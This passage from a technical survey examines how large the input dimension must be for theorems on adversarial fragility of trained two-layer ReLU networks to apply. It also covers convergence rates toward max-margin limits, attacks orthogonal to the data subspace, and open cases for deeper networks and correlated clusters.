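The theorems describe how quantities grow with $d$, so readers can easily overlook how large $d$ has to be. The figures in this subsection are calculated from the published conditions and do not appear in the papers.

Take random points in 10,000 dimensions. Among a dozen of them, the largest inner product is typically about 250, and the size condition of Vardi and colleagues then allows

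$$n\le\frac{10{,}001}{3\cdot251}\approx13 .$$

The theorem therefore covers about a dozen examples. Ignoring constants, the perturbation has length $\sqrt{d/n}\approx29$, or roughly 0.3 of the input norm. The robust network for the same points has a robustness radius of about 49, less than twice that length.

With the constants from the proof, the two-stage perturbation for a dozen random points at $d=10{,}000$ has a length of about 200, which is more than the distance of about 141 between two of the points. The length falls below $\sqrt d/2$ only once there are about 200 examples, and that many random points satisfy the size condition only when $d$ reaches about 8 million. So the theorem applies to the dozen points at $d=10{,}000$ but does not prove that the network is fragile.

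The clustered theorem's assumptions are harder to satisfy. At $d=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, the noise allowance $\Delta$ is about 3,684. Even with exactly orthogonal centres, Assumption 2.2 then requires $k\le0.17$, which rules out even a single cluster. Two orthogonal clusters would need about 1.4 million dimensions at this noise level. With $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$, the assumption allows up to 26 orthogonal clusters at $d=10{,}000$.

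The next table gives the smallest dimension at which each theorem covers ten points or ten clusters. The papers don't state the constants for the last two rows, so those figures are calculated with every constant set to 1.

| Theorem | Ten points or clusters | Smallest $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly orthogonal points, ReLU | random points | 5,400 |
| Nearly orthogonal points, leaky ReLU | random points, slope $\gamma=0.5$ | 340,000 |
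| Clusters, ReLU, limit | orthogonal centres, $\sigma=1/\sqrt d$ | 3,400 |
| Clusters, ReLU, limit | orthogonal centres, $\sigma=1$ | 51 million |
| Feature averaging | orthogonal centres, $\sigma=1$ | $10^{10}$ |
| pReLU, guaranteed radius $0.6\sqrt d$ | orthogonal centres, $\sigma\le0.0044$ | 52,000 |

Here too, meeting the conditions is not enough to prove that the network is non-robust. The constants in the clustered proof require roughly 20,000 clusters, which need at least 14 million dimensions if the clusters are very tight and about $8\cdot10^{14}$ dimensions at $\sigma=1$.

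The experiments found the same behaviour with more points or clusters than the proofs allow. At $d=1{,}000$, the size condition allows about five random points, but Vardi and colleagues used training sets of 32 to 32,000 points. The main synthetic experiment in *Feature Averaging* used ten clusters in a setting where Assumption 2.2 allows none. Min and Vidal's ReLU networks learned class averages from ten clusters in a setting where that assumption allows one.

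The experiments with the most examples are weaker evidence about training, since their networks may have been non-robust only because they were too small. Vardi and colleagues used 1,000 neurons, or about a million parameters at $d=1{,}000$. For 32,000 examples, the robust construction needs 32,000 neurons, and the law of Bubeck and Sellke suggests that a smooth fit takes about 32 million parameters. When there are at most as many examples as dimensions, a robust network of the same size exists, so those experiments do show an effect of training.

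### How close a trained network gets to its limit

How quickly gradient flow approaches its limit depends on how fast the weights grow. For the exponential loss, $\tilde\gamma=\log(1/L)/\|\theta\|^2$ has a finite limit, so $\|\theta\|^2$ eventually grows in proportion to $\log(1/L)$. Considering only the part of the motion along $\theta$ gives

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\le-4\,\tilde\gamma\,L^2\log\frac1L ,$$

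and up to constants the loss cannot fall faster than this. It therefore decreases roughly like $1/t$, and $\|\theta\|$ grows only like $\sqrt{\ln t}$. Any part of the initial weights that training leaves unchanged shrinks relative to the whole like $1/\sqrt{\ln t}$.

For linear classifiers, the margin approaches its optimum at the rate $1/\ln t$. Smorodinsky and colleagues list faster methods for this case. Scaling the step size by the loss improves the rate to $1/t$, and repeatedly rescaling the parameters makes the convergence exponential. It isn't clear whether these methods keep the same implicit bias in non-linear networks.

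In the paper's two-neuron example, biases that start at zero put the decision boundary at the optimum. Training first moves it away and then slowly brings it back. Of 10,000 trials with a step size of 0.05, 2,368 fitted the data. In about a tenth of those, the numerator in the formula for the boundary's position settles at 1 or more. With a numerator of 1, the boundary comes within 0.1 of the optimum after at most about 440,000 steps, but coming within 0.01 takes more than $10^{40}$ steps.

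Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, give an exact description for another tiny network. Their training set has three points on a line, $-1$, $0$ and $1$, with the middle one labelled $-1$ and the others $+1$. The network is

$$f(x)=\max(0,\,wx+b)+\max(0,\,-wx+b)+g .$$

If gradient descent with a constant step size $s$ stays in the region $|w|>|b|$, where all the correct classifiers lie, then after $t$ steps the network is close to

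$$(2|x|-1)\ln(st)+(1-|x|)\ln3$$

for $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. The boundary approaches $|x|=\tfrac12$, which is halfway between the classes and as robust as possible. Setting the expression to zero shows that its distance from $\tfrac12$ is $\ln3/(4\ln(st)-2\ln3)$. This again shrinks like $1/\ln t$, but it is already about 0.04 at $st=1{,}000$, where the total loss is about 0.005. The two neurons share their weights here, so no imbalance between them can persist from the start of training.

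In both examples, the network gets close to its limit in a reasonable time but almost never reaches it exactly. Being close is enough for a fragility theorem. For example, if the limit has a radius of $\sqrt{d/n}$, a network with twice that radius is still fragile when $n$ is large.

The initial weights mainly determine whether a network is already fragile when training stops at an ordinary loss. The continuity argument doesn't estimate when a network becomes fragile, but *Feature Averaging* does for very small initial weights. In that case, the neurons settle into their directions early, and further training mostly enlarges them all together, which doesn't change any classification.

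None of the theorems in the first table covers a network that starts from weights of ordinary size and trains for a finite time, and such a network can be very far from its limit. Suppose it has 1,000 neurons and input dimension $d = 10{,}000$, and each initial weight has variance $1/d$, a standard choice. The hidden weights then start with a squared norm of about 1,000. For a dozen orthogonal examples, the KKT network has a squared parameter norm of only about 0.1 at margin 1 and about 0.7 at margin 7, where the loss per example is below 0.001. Its squared norm would reach 1,000 only at a margin of about 10,000.

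Almost all of this leftover weight is orthogonal to the twelve examples. That part does not affect the network's output at the examples, or when they are perturbed by a linear combination of the examples. It therefore does not prevent the fragility that the KKT theorems describe, but it makes the network sensitive to other perturbations.

### Perturbations that leave the data's subspace

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves that what remains of the initial weights after training can make a network non-robust. The paper assumes that all the data lie in a linear subspace of dimension $d-\ell$, which leaves $\ell$ directions orthogonal to the data. The network has no biases, its output weights stay fixed at $\pm1/\sqrt m$, and each hidden weight is initialized from a Gaussian with variance $1/d$.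 Training uses ordinary or stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss.

Every training step adds multiples of the examples to the weight vectors, so the part $\hat w_j$ of a weight vector orthogonal to the subspace containing the examples keeps its random initial value. Its squared length is about $\ell/d$, and the parts for different neurons are nearly orthogonal when $\ell$ is large compared with $m$.

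To attack a point $x$ that the network classifies as positive, Melamed and colleagues use the perturbation

$$z=\alpha\Bigl(\sum_{j:\,v_j<0}\hat w_j-\sum_{j:\,v_j>0}\hat w_j\Bigr),\qquad\alpha>0 .$$

It raises the input of every negative neuron by about $\alpha\ell/d$ and lowers the input of every positive neuron by about as much. If a fraction $r$ of all neurons are negative and active at $x$, the output falls by at least about $r\sqrt m\,\alpha\ell/d$. Since $z$ has length about $\alpha\sqrt{m\ell/d}$, the length needed to reach the decision boundary is at most about

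$$\frac{|N(x)|}r\sqrt{\frac d\ell} .$$

The theorem gives this bound with an extra factor of $8\sqrt2$. If inputs have norm $\sqrt d$ and constant fractions of the neurons and directions are available, the perturbation is much shorter than the input. This is because the outputs at the margin are at most of order $\log^2d$ after any polynomial number of steps.

The result holds at every point of the subspace where enough opposing neurons are active, including points outside the training set. It holds for any number and arrangement of training examples within the subspace, and training can stop at any time. Unlike the KKT theorems, it restricts the width, requiring $\ell\ge32(m-1)\ln(m^2d)$. At $d=10{,}000$, the network can have at most 21 neurons, even if nearly all directions are orthogonal to the data.

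Perturbations orthogonal to the data have no effect at a KKT point, but this doesn't contradict the result, which describes an earlier stage of training. As training continues, the outputs grow without limit while $\hat w_j$ stays the same, so attacks that leave the subspace need ever longer perturbations. Within the subspace, the length needed converges to its value for the limit network.

A rough estimate shows how large the output must be before an attack within the data's subspace needs a smaller perturbation than one that leaves it. A dozen points in 10,000 dimensions lie in a subspace of dimension 12, so $\ell=9{,}988$. If a quarter of the neurons are negative and active at a point where the output is 5, the perturbation outside the subspace has length about 20, ignoring the factor $8\sqrt2$. The limit network has a radius of about 29 within the subspace. If the trained network already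 has this radius, leaving the subspace takes a smaller perturbation until the output reaches about 7. That may take a long time, since outputs grow only logarithmically.

The remedies also differ. Melamed and colleagues show that smaller initial weights or a large enough penalty on the squared weights can make the network more robust to perturbations outside the subspace. Neither fixes the fragility within the subspace, because feature averaging occurs when the initial weights are tiny, and a penalty on the squared weights favours a small parameter norm, as the max-margin problem does.

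Real images lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, but not exactly in one. Melamed and colleagues find that 98 directions account for 90% of the variance in CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 coordinates. In MNIST, whose images have 784 coordinates, 86 directions account for 90%. Because the images also vary in the remaining directions, training changes the weights in those directions, a case the proof excludes. Their experiments suggest that the initial size of the weights and the penalty have similar effects in deeper networks.

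### Deeper networks and less orderly data

According to Frei and colleagues, Kunin and colleagues extended the general theorem about KKT limits in 2022 to a broader class of networks called quasi-homogeneous. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) extends it to gradient descent with the exponential loss on deep networks that are nearly homogeneous, including some with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the network separates the data strongly enough at some point in training, the direction of its weights converges and the limit satisfies the KKT conditions of a margin problem.

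These results supply only half of a fragility proof, which must also show that every KKT point is fragile for some kind of data. The two-layer argument for that half does not carry over directly to deeper networks. In a deep homogeneous network, the first layer's weights at a KKT point are still combinations of the training examples, so perturbations orthogonal to the data still do not change the output. But the two-layer proof also divides the neurons into those that raise the output and those that lower it, and a first-layer neuron in a deeper network can do both, through different later neurons. A brief search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no theorem that proves this second half for trained networks with more than two layers. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) deals with random weights, as the earlier work on fully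 connected networks did.

Other training methods can change the KKT conditions. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies margins under two alternatives to plain gradient descent and allows a non-Euclidean parameter norm in the max-margin problem. With such a norm, the stationarity equation gives a subgradient of half the squared norm instead of the weights themselves, so a neuron's weight vector need not be a combination of the training examples. The fragility proofs would then need a new starting point. The paper's smoothness assumption also excludes ReLU.

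Correlated clusters are outside the proved range too, although a simple calculation suggests that they can be just as much of a problem. Suppose that all centres have norm $\sqrt d$ and share a common component, so that any two have inner product $ad$ for some $a$ between 0 and 1. Their distance from each other is $\sqrt{2(1-a)d}$, and half of that is the largest possible radius. With balanced classes, the common component cancels in $u=\sum_qy_q\mu_q$, and the linear classifier with weights $u$ has radius

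$$\frac{y_q\,\mu_q\cdot u}{\|u\|}=\sqrt{\frac{(1-a)d}k} .$$

For 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions with $a=\tfrac12$, this is about 7, compared with a possible radius of 50. Their ratio, $\sqrt{k/2}$, is the same as for orthogonal centres. But this calculation concerns one linear classifier and doesn't prove that every KKT point behaves the same way. Assumption 2.2 allows no clusters at this correlation. Subtracting the average from the data, as Min and Vidal did with MNIST among other steps, removes the common component.

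The corollary of Vardi and colleagues, which restricts only the examples on the margin, may not help much with real images. Melamed and colleagues cite a finding by Haim and colleagues that a large portion of CIFAR-10 lies on the margin of a trained network. The corollary would require all of those images to be nearly orthogonal and their number to be less than a third of the input dimension.

If Frei and colleagues' conjecture about larger numbers of clusters is true, gradient flow would converge to fragile networks on data that no linear classifier can separate. Nguyen and colleagues' three-point example is not linearly separable either, yet its limit has the largest possible radius, so non-separable data don't always lead to a fragile limit. However, the example has only one input dimension, so an attack can't spread a perturbation over many directions, as the attacks on the high-dimensional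 networks do.
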